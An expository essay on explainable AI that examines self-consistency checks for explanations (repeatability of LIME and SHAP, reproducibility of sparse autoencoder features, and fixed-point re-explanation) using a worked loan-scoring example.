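# Self-consistency of explanations as a test of trust in explainable AI

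## What it means for an explanation to be consistent with itself

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research on making the outputs of AI models understandable to people. These models are mostly deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can read one by one. Researchers therefore build explainers, which are procedures that take a model and an input and return an explanation of the model's output, such as a heatmap over a photograph or a list of reasons for refusing a loan.

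People in medicine, finance and other fields use these explanations to decide whether to rely on a model. It is hard to tell whether an explanation is good, because there is usually no independent record of how the model reached its output to compare it with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. One response is to test the explanation for self-consistency. If the same explainer gives two different accounts of the same decision, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and a reader can detect this without knowing the correct explanation.

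### Explainers and what they return

Take an imaginary bank whose model scores loan applications from four numbers: income and debts (both in tens of thousands of pounds), missed payments, and years at the current address. The score is

score = income − debts − 2 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

and the bank lends when the score is zero or more. An applicant with an income of 3, debts of 2, two missed payments and five years at the same address scores 3 − 2 − 4 + 0.5 = −2.5, so the bank refuses. The most studied kind of explanation, a feature attribution, gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. Here anyone can read it off the formula: +3 for income, −2 for debts, −4 for missed payments, +0.5 for the address.

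Feature contributions can't be read directly from a neural network, so explainers have to estimate them. LIME, a popular explainer, generates many variations of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, another popular explainer, bases its scores on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. When the input is an image, the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and the attribution is a heatmap.

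Some models come with the explanation built in. A self-interpretable model produces an explanation as a step in making its prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed models whose simplest form is

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

where each h measures how strongly some concept is present in the input x, and each θ is the weight of that concept for this particular input. The concepts and their weights are the explanation, and the prediction is their weighted sum. In a network that they trained on handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which turn up mostly in 7s.

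Language models have brought two further kinds of explanation. These models turn text into long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites those activations as a few active features, ideally ones a person can name, and then reconstructs the activations from them. A self-explanation is the language model's own account, in words, of its answer or behaviour. If the bank gave the application to a chatbot, got a refusal and asked why, the reply "because of the missed payments" would be a self-explanation. That reply would be more text from the same model, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the refusal.

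### Faithful, plausible, sufficient

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it sounds right to a person. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that an explanation can have one of these properties without the other. If the bank's model actually relied on postcodes, "missed payments" would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The faithful explanation, "postcode", would be alarming.

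Measuring faithfulness requires a proxy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed features from the input, measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell, and checked whether these drops correlated with the explainer's scores. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. The most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description of it, which is no use to anybody, so every readable explanation leaves something out. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) formalizes this by proving that no single explanation that simplifies a model can stay faithful to it under every distribution of inputs.

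The third term, sufficient, describes an explanation whose selected features alone lead the model to the same output. Whether an explanation meets this definition depends on what values the other features are given. For example, a terse explainer might name only debts and missed payments. If income and address are set to zero, the score is −2 − 4 = −6, still a refusal, so the two features look sufficient. But an applicant with the same debts and missed payments and an income of £100,000 would score at least 4 and get the loan.

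*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) defines sufficiency much more strictly for models that output a number. The selected features are sufficient only if every admissible way of filling in the others keeps the output within a fixed tolerance δ of the original, so that |F(z) − F(x)| ≤ δ for every completed input z. Debts and missed payments fail that test badly. With income added to the list, only the address can vary. If time at the address ranges from 0 to 20 years, the score stays between −3 and −1, which is always a refusal and never more than 1.5 from the original.

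Setting features to zero is still the common choice because it takes little computation. In the loan example, however, an income of zero describes an applicant who has no income rather than one whose income is unknown, and the model scores the applicant accordingly.

### Trust that the evidence warrants

Explanations are good at making people trust a model more than the evidence warrants. Dembinsky and colleagues cite findings that people accept a model's predictions more readily when an explanation comes with them, often without examining the explanation. Examining it more closely does not necessarily help. If a heatmap for a photograph of a cow highlights the grass, the explainer may be correctly showing that the model relies on grass, or the model may be fine and the explainer faulty. A heatmap that highlights the cow is no more reliable, since a faulty explainer could produce it for a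 model that relies on grass.

Warranted trust needs evidence that would have come out differently if the explanation were wrong. Schuster and Boge look for this evidence in robustness, quoting the biologist Richard Levins's line that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If several explainers with different weaknesses give the same result, that result is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them. But they could still all be wrong, so Schuster and Boge add that each explainer should first give consistent results of its own across distinct but related cases. They also say that this consistency is not enough for trust by itself. An explainer that returned "missed payments" for every application would be perfectly consistent but worthless.

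Still, unlike most evidence about explanations, a consistency check needs neither ground truth nor human opinions about what looks right.

### How consistency became a criterion

Most lists of what makes an explanation good don't include giving the same answer twice. In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues trace the oldest formulation of this criterion to Andrews and colleagues in 1995. They report that Andrews and colleagues counted an explanation method as consistent if it produces equivalent results when repeated.

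Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave a different list of three criteria in 2018: explicitness (are the explanations immediate and understandable?), faithfulness (do the scores indicate true importance?) and stability (how consistent are the explanations for similar inputs?). They did not include consistency across repeated runs on the same input. Their own models hardly needed that criterion, since a trained network with fixed weights computes the same explanation for the same input every time. They reported that most explainers that work on an already trained model give unstable explanations for similar inputs.

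By 2023, researchers had named consistency and continuity as separate properties. Dembinsky and colleagues report that Nauta and colleagues drew up twelve properties, the "Co-12", covering an explanation's content, presentation and user. The content properties include consistency, meaning that the explainer is deterministic, and continuity, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues keep this distinction in their own list of seven properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity (their word for faithfulness), continuity, consistency and efficiency. They define consistency as giving the same explanation for identical cases, and say that few authors explicitly consider it.

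Their count of metrics fits the remark. They sorted the published metrics into 41 groups, of which 18 directly target fidelity and two target consistency. They suggest that the field needs fewer consistency metrics because consistency is straightforward to quantify. This is probably right, since the consistency metrics require only observation, whereas every continuity metric requires someone to alter the input or the model. But a check this easy should be routine, so it is odd that so few authors mention it.

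Some of the lists, including the Co-12, also expect similar explanations from different models trained on the same data. Dembinsky and colleagues rightly reject this. Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and a faithful explainer should then give different explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that models with indistinguishable accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input. In an experiment in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, SHAP explanations of several equally accurate models disagreed, even on the order in which the features mattered. This doesn't show that SHAP is unreliable, because the models may really have differed, so a fair test of whether an explainer repeats its results should keep the model fixed.

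The vocabulary, unfortunately, is a mess. *S-LIME* (2021) uses "stability" for repeated runs on the same input, while for Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola stability concerns similar inputs, a property that *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) describes as being "robust". It is clearer to give each idea its own word:

- Repeatability: the same explainer, run again on the same model and input, gives the same explanation.
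- Stability: similar inputs receive similar explanations.
- Invariance: the explanation stays the same under a change that should not affect it.

Even with the terms defined, the claim "this model has stable explanations" is incomplete because it doesn't name the explainer. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* that stability belongs to a model and an explainer together, and that claims about it are scientifically invalid unless researchers have compared several explainers.

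### Four checks and the claims they test

The simplest way to test whether the scores come from the model is to run the explainer again on the same model and input. LIME draws its variations of the loan application at random, so a second run uses different variations and might rank debts above missed payments, reversing the first run's order. In that case, part of the explanation the applicant read came from the random sampling.

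A trained SAE will normally give the same features for the same activations. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites findings that individual features may differ when a second SAE is trained from scratch, while the subspaces they occupy (roughly, the directions that groups of features cover between them) remain reproducible. So an explanation can be repeatable with the same SAE and still depend on which SAE was used.

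Re-explanation means turning an explainer's output back into an input and applying the explainer to it again. The rule for turning it back is called the support function, and the usual one is the zeroing described above. Suppose the bank's explainer keeps every feature whose contribution is at least a quarter the size of the largest. On the first pass it keeps income, debts and missed payments and drops the address. If the address is set to zero and the explainer is run again, it keeps the same three features. *Fixed Point Explainability* (La Malfa, Vadillo et al., 2025) calls such a result a fixed point explanation, meaning one that re-explanation leaves unchanged. The paper takes the idea from the "why regress" in the philosophy of science, the principle that one can question a good explanation again by the same means and learn something more.

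This tests whether the selected features can support the explanation without the rest of the input. If the second pass selects different features, or the model's output flips, the discarded part may have mattered. Or the zeroed input may be so unlike the training data that we can learn little from the model's response to it.

A third check changes something that should not matter, to test whether the explanation depends only on what the model responds to. The bank could switch to recording income in pounds and shrink the weight on income to match, so that every applicant keeps the same score. The attribution should then stay the same (invariance). Or one applicant's income could rise by a pound, and the explanation should barely change (stability). This check is the most contestable because somebody has to decide what should not matter. Where a model's output jumps at a threshold, a faithful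 explanation may have to jump too. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that a locally faithful explainer cannot also be stable at such a point.

The last check, for self-explanations, tests whether a model behaves as its explanation predicts. The chatbot said it refused the loan because of the missed payments. Testing this means deleting them from the application and resubmitting it. If the chatbot follows the bank's formula, the score becomes 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 and it approves the loan, as its stated reason implied. If it still refused, the missed payments could not have decided the outcome.

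A model's explanation of itself has to be checked against that model's own current behaviour, since further training can change how it behaves. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) scores self-explanations this way. In one of its comparisons, a second model's explanations of the first model's behaviour were right 78.5% of the time, and the first model's own explanations were right more often.

### One word, several meanings

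"Self-consistency" could describe any of these checks, and researchers have used it for different ones. For an explainer, the most literal meaning is that an explanation agrees with itself under re-explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues, however, use "self-consistent" to mean deterministic, which is repeatability.

La Malfa and colleagues use "self-consistency" in two ways within one paper. In their results for image classifiers, it means that the model's predicted class stays the same through the rounds of re-explanation. An explainer could select different pixels each time and still count as self-consistent, as long as the prediction stayed "cat". The second sense applies to prototype-based models, which justify a prediction by pointing to the most similar of a small set of representative examples. A prototype is self-consistent if, after the model decodes it into an image and encodes that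 image again, the nearest prototype is the original one.

Self-consistency has a stricter meaning in work on graph networks, which are models that take in linked items such as the atoms of a molecule. The explanation there is a mask, a set of scores for the parts of the graph. It is self-consistent if the model produces the same mask when given its own explanation as input, and producing the same prediction is not enough. For a language model's self-explanations, self-consistency means that the explanation agrees with the model's other outputs.

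"Self-consistency" is also the name of a technique for getting more accurate answers from a language model. It samples several chains of reasoning for the same question and keeps the final answer that most of them reach, without checking whether their explanations agree. If nine of ten chains end in refusing a loan, each for a different stated reason, the technique still selects refusal.

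## Running the same explainer again on the same input

A repeatability check keeps the model and input fixed, so any difference between runs is noise from the explainer. The expected amount of noise depends on how the explainer works.

### Where the randomness enters

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, set out how LIME works on tabular data. Applied to the imaginary bank, the steps are:

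1. LIME invents a large number of artificial applicants, drawing each feature at random from a normal distribution fitted to the bank's data.
2. It gives each artificial applicant a weight, which is higher the closer they are to the real one.
3. It runs the bank's model on all of them and records the scores.
4. It picks out a handful of features that best predict those scores.
5. It fits a linear model to these features, in which the heavily weighted applicants count for more. The coefficients are the explanation.

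Only the first step is random, but every later step depends on which applicants LIME generates in it. This would hardly matter with the bank's simple formula, because almost any sample is enough to recover a straight line. A real model has curves and jumps, so the straight line that fits it best changes with the sample. Step 4 can add to the variation, because a feature near the cut-off may be selected in one run and not in the next.

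SHAP has two places where randomness can enter. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the model's output when that feature becomes known, taken over every combination of other features that might already be known:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from a group of other people, called the background. An exact calculation needs 2^(d−1) subsets for each feature, which is 8 for the bank's four features but over half a million for 20, so SHAP usually samples the subsets. It usually samples the background as well.

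For the bank's formula, the choice of subsets makes no difference, because income moves the score by the same amount whatever else is known. Each Shapley value is the feature's weight times the gap between the applicant and the background average, so it changes with the background. Suppose one run draws a background with an average income of 3.5 and average debts of 1.2. The applicant, with an income of 3 and debts of 2, gets −0.5 for income and −0.8 for debts. If the next run's background averages are 4.0 and 1.4, the Shapley values are −1.0 and −0.6, and income now has a larger effect than debts.

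Other explainers involve no random draws. Integrated gradients, for example, moves in a straight line from a reference input to the real one and adds up how steeply the model's output responds to each feature along the way. A second run repeats the same arithmetic. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, audited several explainers on models that detect network attacks. Integrated gradients, the related method DeepLIFT, and SHAP, which they had set up to be deterministic, all got perfect repeatability scores in every configuration.

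Those perfect scores don't show whether the explanations are good, because these explainers could not have failed. For this reason, the online catalogue of metrics that accompanies the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, hosted by the German research centre DFKI, lists the check as necessary only for nondeterministic explainers. Fixing LIME's random seed also gives it a perfect score, because the output then repeats exactly. That output is still one arbitrary draw out of many, and fixing the seed hides the noise.

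### Measuring the difference between runs

The strictest measure in the DFKI catalogue is the share of runs that give identical explanations. This suits short lists of reasons or rules but is too strict for numerical scores, which nearly always differ in some decimal place. Another option is the variance of each feature's score across runs, which shows which features are unstable but not whether the ranking of features changes.

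Since people mostly read the top of the list, many researchers compare only the k highest-ranked features. The Jaccard overlap is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists divided by the number that appear in either. If one run's top three are missed payments, debts and income, and another's are missed payments, debts and address, the lists share two features out of four, so the overlap is 0.5. Two lists with the same three features in a different order have an overlap of 1. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) instead uses the rank correlation between the scores from each pair of LIME runs, which does depend on order, and averages it over all pairs.

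Visani and colleagues designed two indices specifically for LIME, both running from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) takes each pair of runs, counts the features that both linear models use, divides by the number of features each model is allowed, and averages over all pairs. The two lists above would score 67. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how often the 95% confidence intervals for each coefficient overlap between runs. A noisy fit has wide intervals, which overlap easily, so a high CSI doesn't guarantee that the coefficients were similar across runs.

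They tried both indices on a credit model trained on loan records from Italian financial institutions, running LIME ten times on the same customer to produce seven-feature explanations. The explanations were consistent when the settings were well chosen. They were completely different when two settings were badly chosen (how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and how strongly the fit shrinks its coefficients). Computing the indices took under 12 seconds on a laptop, so computing time is not a good reason to skip the check.

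### How often SHAP changes its answer

Hwang, Lee and colleagues ran the most thorough recent test in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026). They trained five kinds of model on four tabular datasets, two of them about credit. They explained each prediction five times, using a background of 100 people, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. This gave them ten pairs of explanations to compare for each person.

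One applicant in the German credit data was an extreme case. The model was 94% confident that this person was a bad risk. Two of the five explainer runs had no top-three feature in common. Credit history ranked anywhere from 3rd to 11th, and no feature made the top three in more than three runs. The median applicant in the same data had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

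How often explanations differed between runs depended heavily on the dataset. With one type of neural network, the top feature differed in 4.4% of pairs on the German credit data and 5.9% on a diabetes dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger set of borrowers, it differed in 42.9% of pairs, and the top three features changed in 49%. High confidence in a prediction did not ensure a stable explanation, and on Give Me Some Credit, explanations were sometimes less stable for confident predictions.

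The usual measure of distance between two sets of scores (square the differences, add them up, take the root) detected almost none of this. Hwang and colleagues compared each distance with what a randomized model of explanations would produce, and the share of pairs that exceeded that level rounded to zero. They attribute this to many features having similar scores, so that tiny changes could reorder them. A bank that checked only the distances would conclude that its explanations were stable while sending different reasons to the same customer.

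Raising the background from 100 people to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with a changed top three from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training cases as the background cut it to about zero. A larger background takes more computing time, though. Even with a background of 100, explaining 9,000 borrowers once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. Running the explainer five times is practical for a single contested refusal but might not be for every decision.

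### Averaging removes noise but not bias

An obvious remedy is to run the explainer many times and average the scores. Suppose two features score 0.30 and 0.26 on average, and each run adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. The gap between them averages 0.04, with a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071. The order flips whenever the error in the gap is worse than −0.04, which happens in about 29% of runs. (Two runs disagree with each other more often than that, in 2 × 0.29 × 0.71 ≈ 41% of pairs, so the pairwise figures above are not the rate at which a single run goes wrong.)

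Averaging 16 runs divides the standard deviation by √16 = 4. The gap is still 0.04, but its standard deviation falls to about 0.018, so the order flips in only about 1% of such averages. Averaging four runs would reduce the flip rate to about 13%.

Now suppose that the second feature's true score is 0.34, and the explainer understates it by 0.08 every time. The user sees the same numbers as before, and the averages still settle at 0.30 and 0.26, but this order is wrong. Averaging now makes the explanation more repeatable but less likely to be right. A single run would show the true order 29% of the time, while the average of 16 runs would show it 1% of the time.

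Something like this happens with a popular shortcut for SHAP, which replaces the random background with 100 cluster centres found by the K-Means algorithm. The centres hardly vary between runs, so neither do the explanations. Hwang and colleagues compared them with explanations that used the whole training set as background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from this reference in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, but in only 6% with ordinary random sampling, even though random sampling varies more between runs. Whether to call this bias is debatable because, as Hwang and colleagues note, a different background strictly speaking changes the question being answered. But someone who reads "your three main reasons" on a refusal letter cannot tell which background the bank used.

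LIME has the same trade-off. Its linear fit includes a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, which reduces their variance but adds some bias. With a large enough penalty, every run would return scores close to zero, and the explanations would look very stable. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore measures stability, using the VSI and CSI, separately from adherence, which is how well LIME's linear model fits the outputs of the model it is explaining. Visani and colleagues likewise warn that LIME's explanations can agree across runs and still not be close to the model.

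The choice of artificial inputs can also produce a perfect score. In the network-attack audit, ordinary LIME picked the same top features on every run in six of twelve combinations of model and dataset. But it can invent impossible records, such as traffic that carries TCP flags without using the TCP protocol. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and repaired such records, the average overlap in those six cases fell from 1.0 to 0.575. The perfect repeatability evidently depended on how LIME sampled, so it should not be credited to the model. The new version was not clearly better in other respects, and for neural networks its scores tracked the model's behaviour less well on the researchers' faithfulness test.

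### Retraining the model

Some studies retrain the model with a different random seed, explain the new model, and report the difference between the explanations as instability. But that difference may come from the model rather than the explainer, because the retrained model may work differently. Suppose debts and missed payments tend to go together among the bank's customers. Two training runs may then produce equally accurate models, one that relies mainly on debts and one that relies mainly on missed payments. An explainer that gave both models the same explanation would be wrong about at least one of them.

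Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, shows that models with nearly equal accuracy can differ in which genes they rely on. She fitted 10,000 simple linear classifiers to distinguish tumour samples from normal tissue by gene activity, varying how strongly the training penalized large weights. The average accuracy of the most and least penalized groups differed by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes for the strongly penalized models in 73 of 100 splits of the data, and for the weakly penalized models in none. SHAP is deterministic for this kind of model, so the disagreement came from the models themselves, and every explanation would have passed the repeatability check.

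Averaging is a much worse remedy here than it is for noise. Averaging repeated runs on one model estimates that model's score, but an average over different models may not describe any of them. Bensmail simulated researchers who average explanations across many models and report the top 50 genes, which is common practice in genomics. For 43 of the 50 simulated researchers, the reported list combined the typical genes of both groups more fully than any model they had fitted. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 lists. She also refitted a published workflow on 20 resamplings of its patients, and the closest refit contained 23 of the 50 genes on the averaged list.

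To find out where a disagreement comes from, researchers can vary one seed at a time. Hwang and colleagues did this and found that retraining the model generally changed explanations more on their two small datasets, while rerunning the explainer changed them more on the two large ones. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared five model seeds with five explainer seeds on models of student performance. The five models performed equally well, but changing the model's seed affected the feature scores far more than changing the explainer's. Seeds also matter for graph networks that learn to produce their own explanations. Neither source seems to be consistently larger, so researchers who change both seeds at once can't tell which one to address.

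Disagreement between models matters to the person affected even when each explanation is correct. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that two types of model can classify someone identically and still differ in what that person would have to change to get another result. An applicant refused by a bank needs the explanation of the model the bank used, and may reasonably ask why the bank chose that model.

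### Retraining the explainer

Sparse autoencoders raise a harder problem because the explainer itself has to be trained. Its training starts from random weights, so researchers can retrain it with a new seed while leaving the language model unchanged. If the features change, the language model can't be the cause.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each feature has one vector that determines when it activates and another that determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Because features come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to match the features of two SAEs one to one, once for each kind of vector, making the paired vectors as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with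 a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means that two vectors point the same way).

By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some unshared features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

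Other results suggest that reproducibility depends heavily on the size of the SAE. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an SAE with only 15 features was almost fully reproducible, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that matches between seeds became rarer as SAEs grew. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the older language model GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with another seed.

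| Features in the SAE | Found again with another seed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.3% | *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* |
| 512 | 91.8% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 16,384 | about 75% | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 32,768 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
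| 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

The language models and matching rules differ from row to row, so the exact percentages aren't comparable. But Paulo and Belrose saw the same decline when they varied only the number of features on a single model. They also found that an older SAE design gave more reproducible features than the newer one they mainly studied. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that nobody should treat its features as the complete list of those the model really uses.

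The unshared features may be part of a correct explanation rather than noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The ones that rarely reappeared mattered less, and removing them barely harmed the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. They were also more often about surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Together, though, they covered much the same region of the activations in each run, like the reproducible subspaces mentioned earlier. Similarly, directions on a map can use north and east or north-east and north-west. Both sets describe the same place correctly although they share no axis, and some inputs likewise have several correct explanations.

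That is reassuring for researchers who want to know which region of the activations matters, but less so for those looking for a particular feature. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check that the model will never lie. Finding no feature for lying in a single SAE is weak evidence that the model has none, because an SAE trained with another seed might have found one.

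## Explaining an explanation until it stops changing

Re-explanation turns an explainer's output back into an input and explains it again, repeating until the explanation stops changing, whereas a repeatability check uses the same input every time. La Malfa and colleagues formalized re-explanation and proved that it converges for several kinds of explainer. Convergence is easy to achieve, and some explainers converge without taking any account of the model.

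### The method

Write ε for the explainer, f for the model and s for the support function. Applying ε and then s turns one input into another of the same kind, so the two can run again on the result:

x₀ = x

xₖ = s(ε(xₖ₋₁; f)) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Each xₖ is a recursive explanation. The sequence converges if xₖ stays the same from some round onwards. The input it settles on, x*, is a fixed point because s(ε(x*; f)) = x*.

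When the explainer returns scores, someone also has to choose a rule for which features to keep. In the loan example, the applicant starts as x₀ = (3, 2, 2, 5), where the values represent income, debts, missed payments and years at the address. The bank's rule first drops years at the address, so x₁ = (3, 2, 2, 0). It then drops nothing, so x₂ = x₁ and the sequence has converged.

The definitions assume that the explainer is deterministic. Ordinary LIME samples randomly, so two identical rounds in a row don't guarantee that the next will match. If a borderline feature has a 5% chance of dropping out on each run, it has only a 36% chance of remaining after 20 runs, and under zeroing, a dropped feature never comes back. A repeatability check should therefore come first.

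Convergence shows only that the explanation stopped changing. La Malfa and colleagues therefore also choose a property P and check whether the model's output satisfies P in every round, starting with the original input. If it does and the sequence converges, the explanation has a certificate for P. The applicant scores −2.5 at first and 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 without the address. Both scores mean refusal, so the explanation has a certificate for "refused". If the decision had changed, the bank would know in which round it changed and which features had just been removed.

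The paper describes such a certificate as holding "up to infinity", but this guarantee amounts to a few ordinary checks. After convergence, every round gives the model the same input, so the model returns the same output. The certificate doesn't cover other applicants, or this applicant with nonzero values in the dropped fields.

The result also depends on the choice of P, which in the paper's main example is that the model predicts the correct label. An image that the model misclassifies fails this test before the explainer runs, so the result partly measures the model's accuracy. A better property for judging an explanation is that the model keeps predicting its original class, whether or not that class is correct. P could also include stability under small changes to the input, but La Malfa and colleagues note that this is computationally hard to verify.

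### Why deleting features has to end

Suppose the explainer never selects a feature that is already zero. Each round that changes the input then removes at least one feature. An applicant with four features can lose at most four, and an image of 32 × 32 pixels can lose at most 1,024, so the changes have to stop. Once a round removes nothing, the next input is identical to the last one, and a deterministic explainer will give the same explanation in every later round.

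This argument doesn't depend on any facts about the model. It applies equally well to an explainer that removes one feature per round in alphabetical order, which would converge once no features were left.

La Malfa and colleagues prove a related result from a different assumption. Write g(A) for the features that the explainer keeps when only the features in A are present. The explainer is monotonic if

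A ⊆ B implies g(A) ⊆ g(B)

so that adding features to the input never pushes out one that the explainer had selected. A theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski says that a monotonic function on a complete lattice always has a fixed point. A complete lattice is, roughly, an ordered collection in which every group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The subsets of a finite list of features form one, so a fixed point exists for every input.

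With finitely many features, this follows without the general theorem. If we start with the full set I, then g(I) ⊆ I, because the explainer can only select from the features it is given. Applying g to both sides gives g(g(I)) ⊆ g(I), and so on. Each set is contained in the one before it, and since I is finite, the sets eventually stop shrinking.

Monotonicity is a strong assumption, and any rule that compares features with each other is likely to break it. The bank's explainer compares each contribution with the largest, so it keeps the address when that is the only non-zero feature but drops it when missed payments are also present. A top-three list fails in the same way. The theorem doesn't cover these common rules, though the simpler deletion argument shows that they converge under zeroing. An absolute cut-off, such as keeping every feature that contributes at least one point, is monotonic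 as long as the contributions don't depend on which other features are present.

Neither argument applies if discarded features can return. Zeroing a patch of a photograph turns it black, so a researcher might prefer to blur the patch or fill it with average values. La Malfa and colleagues try several such alternatives and warn that a support function that reintroduces discarded features would disrupt the process.

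It can even prevent the process from ending. Suppose a model adds two features with values 4 and 2, both have an average of 5, and the explainer keeps the one with the larger value. The support function gives the kept feature its original value and the dropped one its average.

1. The input is (4, 2), so the explainer keeps the first feature.
2. The input is now (4, 5), so it keeps the second.
3. The input is now (5, 2), so it keeps the first.
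4. The input is (4, 5) again, and the last two steps repeat for ever.

In rounds 2 and 3 the explainer chose a feature because of a value that the support function had made up.

### Explainers that cannot fail

The simplest explainer that always passes returns the whole input as its explanation. Nothing drops out, so x₁ = x₀ and every input is a fixed point. The model's class never changes either, so every explanation also receives the certificate for keeping the class. But a loan applicant who asked why the bank refused would be told only that the decision was based on everything on the form.

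One of the paper's theorems seems to rule this out, but it is false as stated. According to the theorem, fixed point explanations have minimal cost under any monotone cost function. Such a function, for example the number of features, never falls when features are added. The whole-input explainer trivially meets the theorem's monotonicity assumption because g(A) = A. But if cost is the number of features, the full application is a fixed point with a cost of four, and missed payments alone is a fixed point with a cost of one, so they can't both be minimal. The proof argues that the subset of features with the smallest explanation has the lowest cost, but it doesn't show that a fixed point has to be that subset.

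If g is monotone, repeatedly applying it to the full input I leads to the largest fixed point among subsets of I. Let F be any fixed point made up of the input's features. Since F ⊆ I, applying g to both sides gives F = g(F) ⊆ g(I). Applying it again gives F ⊆ g(g(I)), and so on. Every set in the sequence therefore contains F, including the fixed point where the sequence settles.

If each round can only remove features, the last explanation is at least as short as the earlier ones, but a much shorter one might still have been enough.

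Top-k explainers are nearly as safe from failure. For example, a model might have four features, A, B, C and D, which contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a total, and assign a certain class if the total is at least 5. The full input totals 10, so it gets the class. The explainer scores each feature by how far the total falls when that feature is set to zero. It keeps the top two, A and B, and sets C and D to zero. On the second pass, C and D score 0 because they are already zero, so the explainer keeps A and B again.

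The explanation will stop changing after one step for any k and any input, provided that the surviving features still score above zero. This follows from the rule itself, so it can't count as evidence for the explanation. Whether the model keeps the class depends on k. It keeps the class with the top two features, which total 7, but not with only the top one, which scores 4.

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that explanations with a certificate are faithful, because the model kept the property P without the dropped features, so what remains must indicate true importance. The model did keep P, if "without" means "with zeros in place of", but it doesn't follow that the remaining features are the important ones. An explainer that doesn't use the model at all, and always keeps the first and last features on the list, would return A and D here. Their total is 5, so the model keeps the class,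 the second pass changes nothing, and the explanation gets its certificate, even though it leaves out B, which contributes three times as much as D.

### One model, two verdicts

Many rules set the cut-off from the scores themselves. A natural one is to keep every feature that scores at or above the mean. After the first round, though, somebody has to decide whether the zeroed features still count towards the mean. Here are both versions for the four-feature model:

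| Round | Mean over all four positions | Kept | Mean over surviving features | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | A, B | 2.5 | A, B |
| 2 | 1.75 | A, B | 3.5 | A |
| 3 | 1.75 | A, B | 4 | A |

The first version stops at A and B, with a total of 7, and receives a certificate. The second stops at A alone, with a total of 4, and the model no longer predicts the class in round 2. Both versions use the same model, input and scores for A and B, so the different results come entirely from the selection rule.

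The cut-off rule guarantees both results. If the mean is taken over all positions, dropping features lowers it, so every feature that passed the first cut-off also passes the next. If the mean is taken over only the surviving features, the smallest of them is always below it unless they are all equal, so the rule keeps cutting until only the largest feature is left (or several that tie for largest). With this second version, the class stays the same only if the largest feature is enough to produce it alone.

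The result is predictable because the model simply adds up the contributions of its features. Each contribution is the same whatever other features are present, so a second pass gives the same scores as the first. When features interact, removing one changes the scores of the others, so a second pass can reveal something new.

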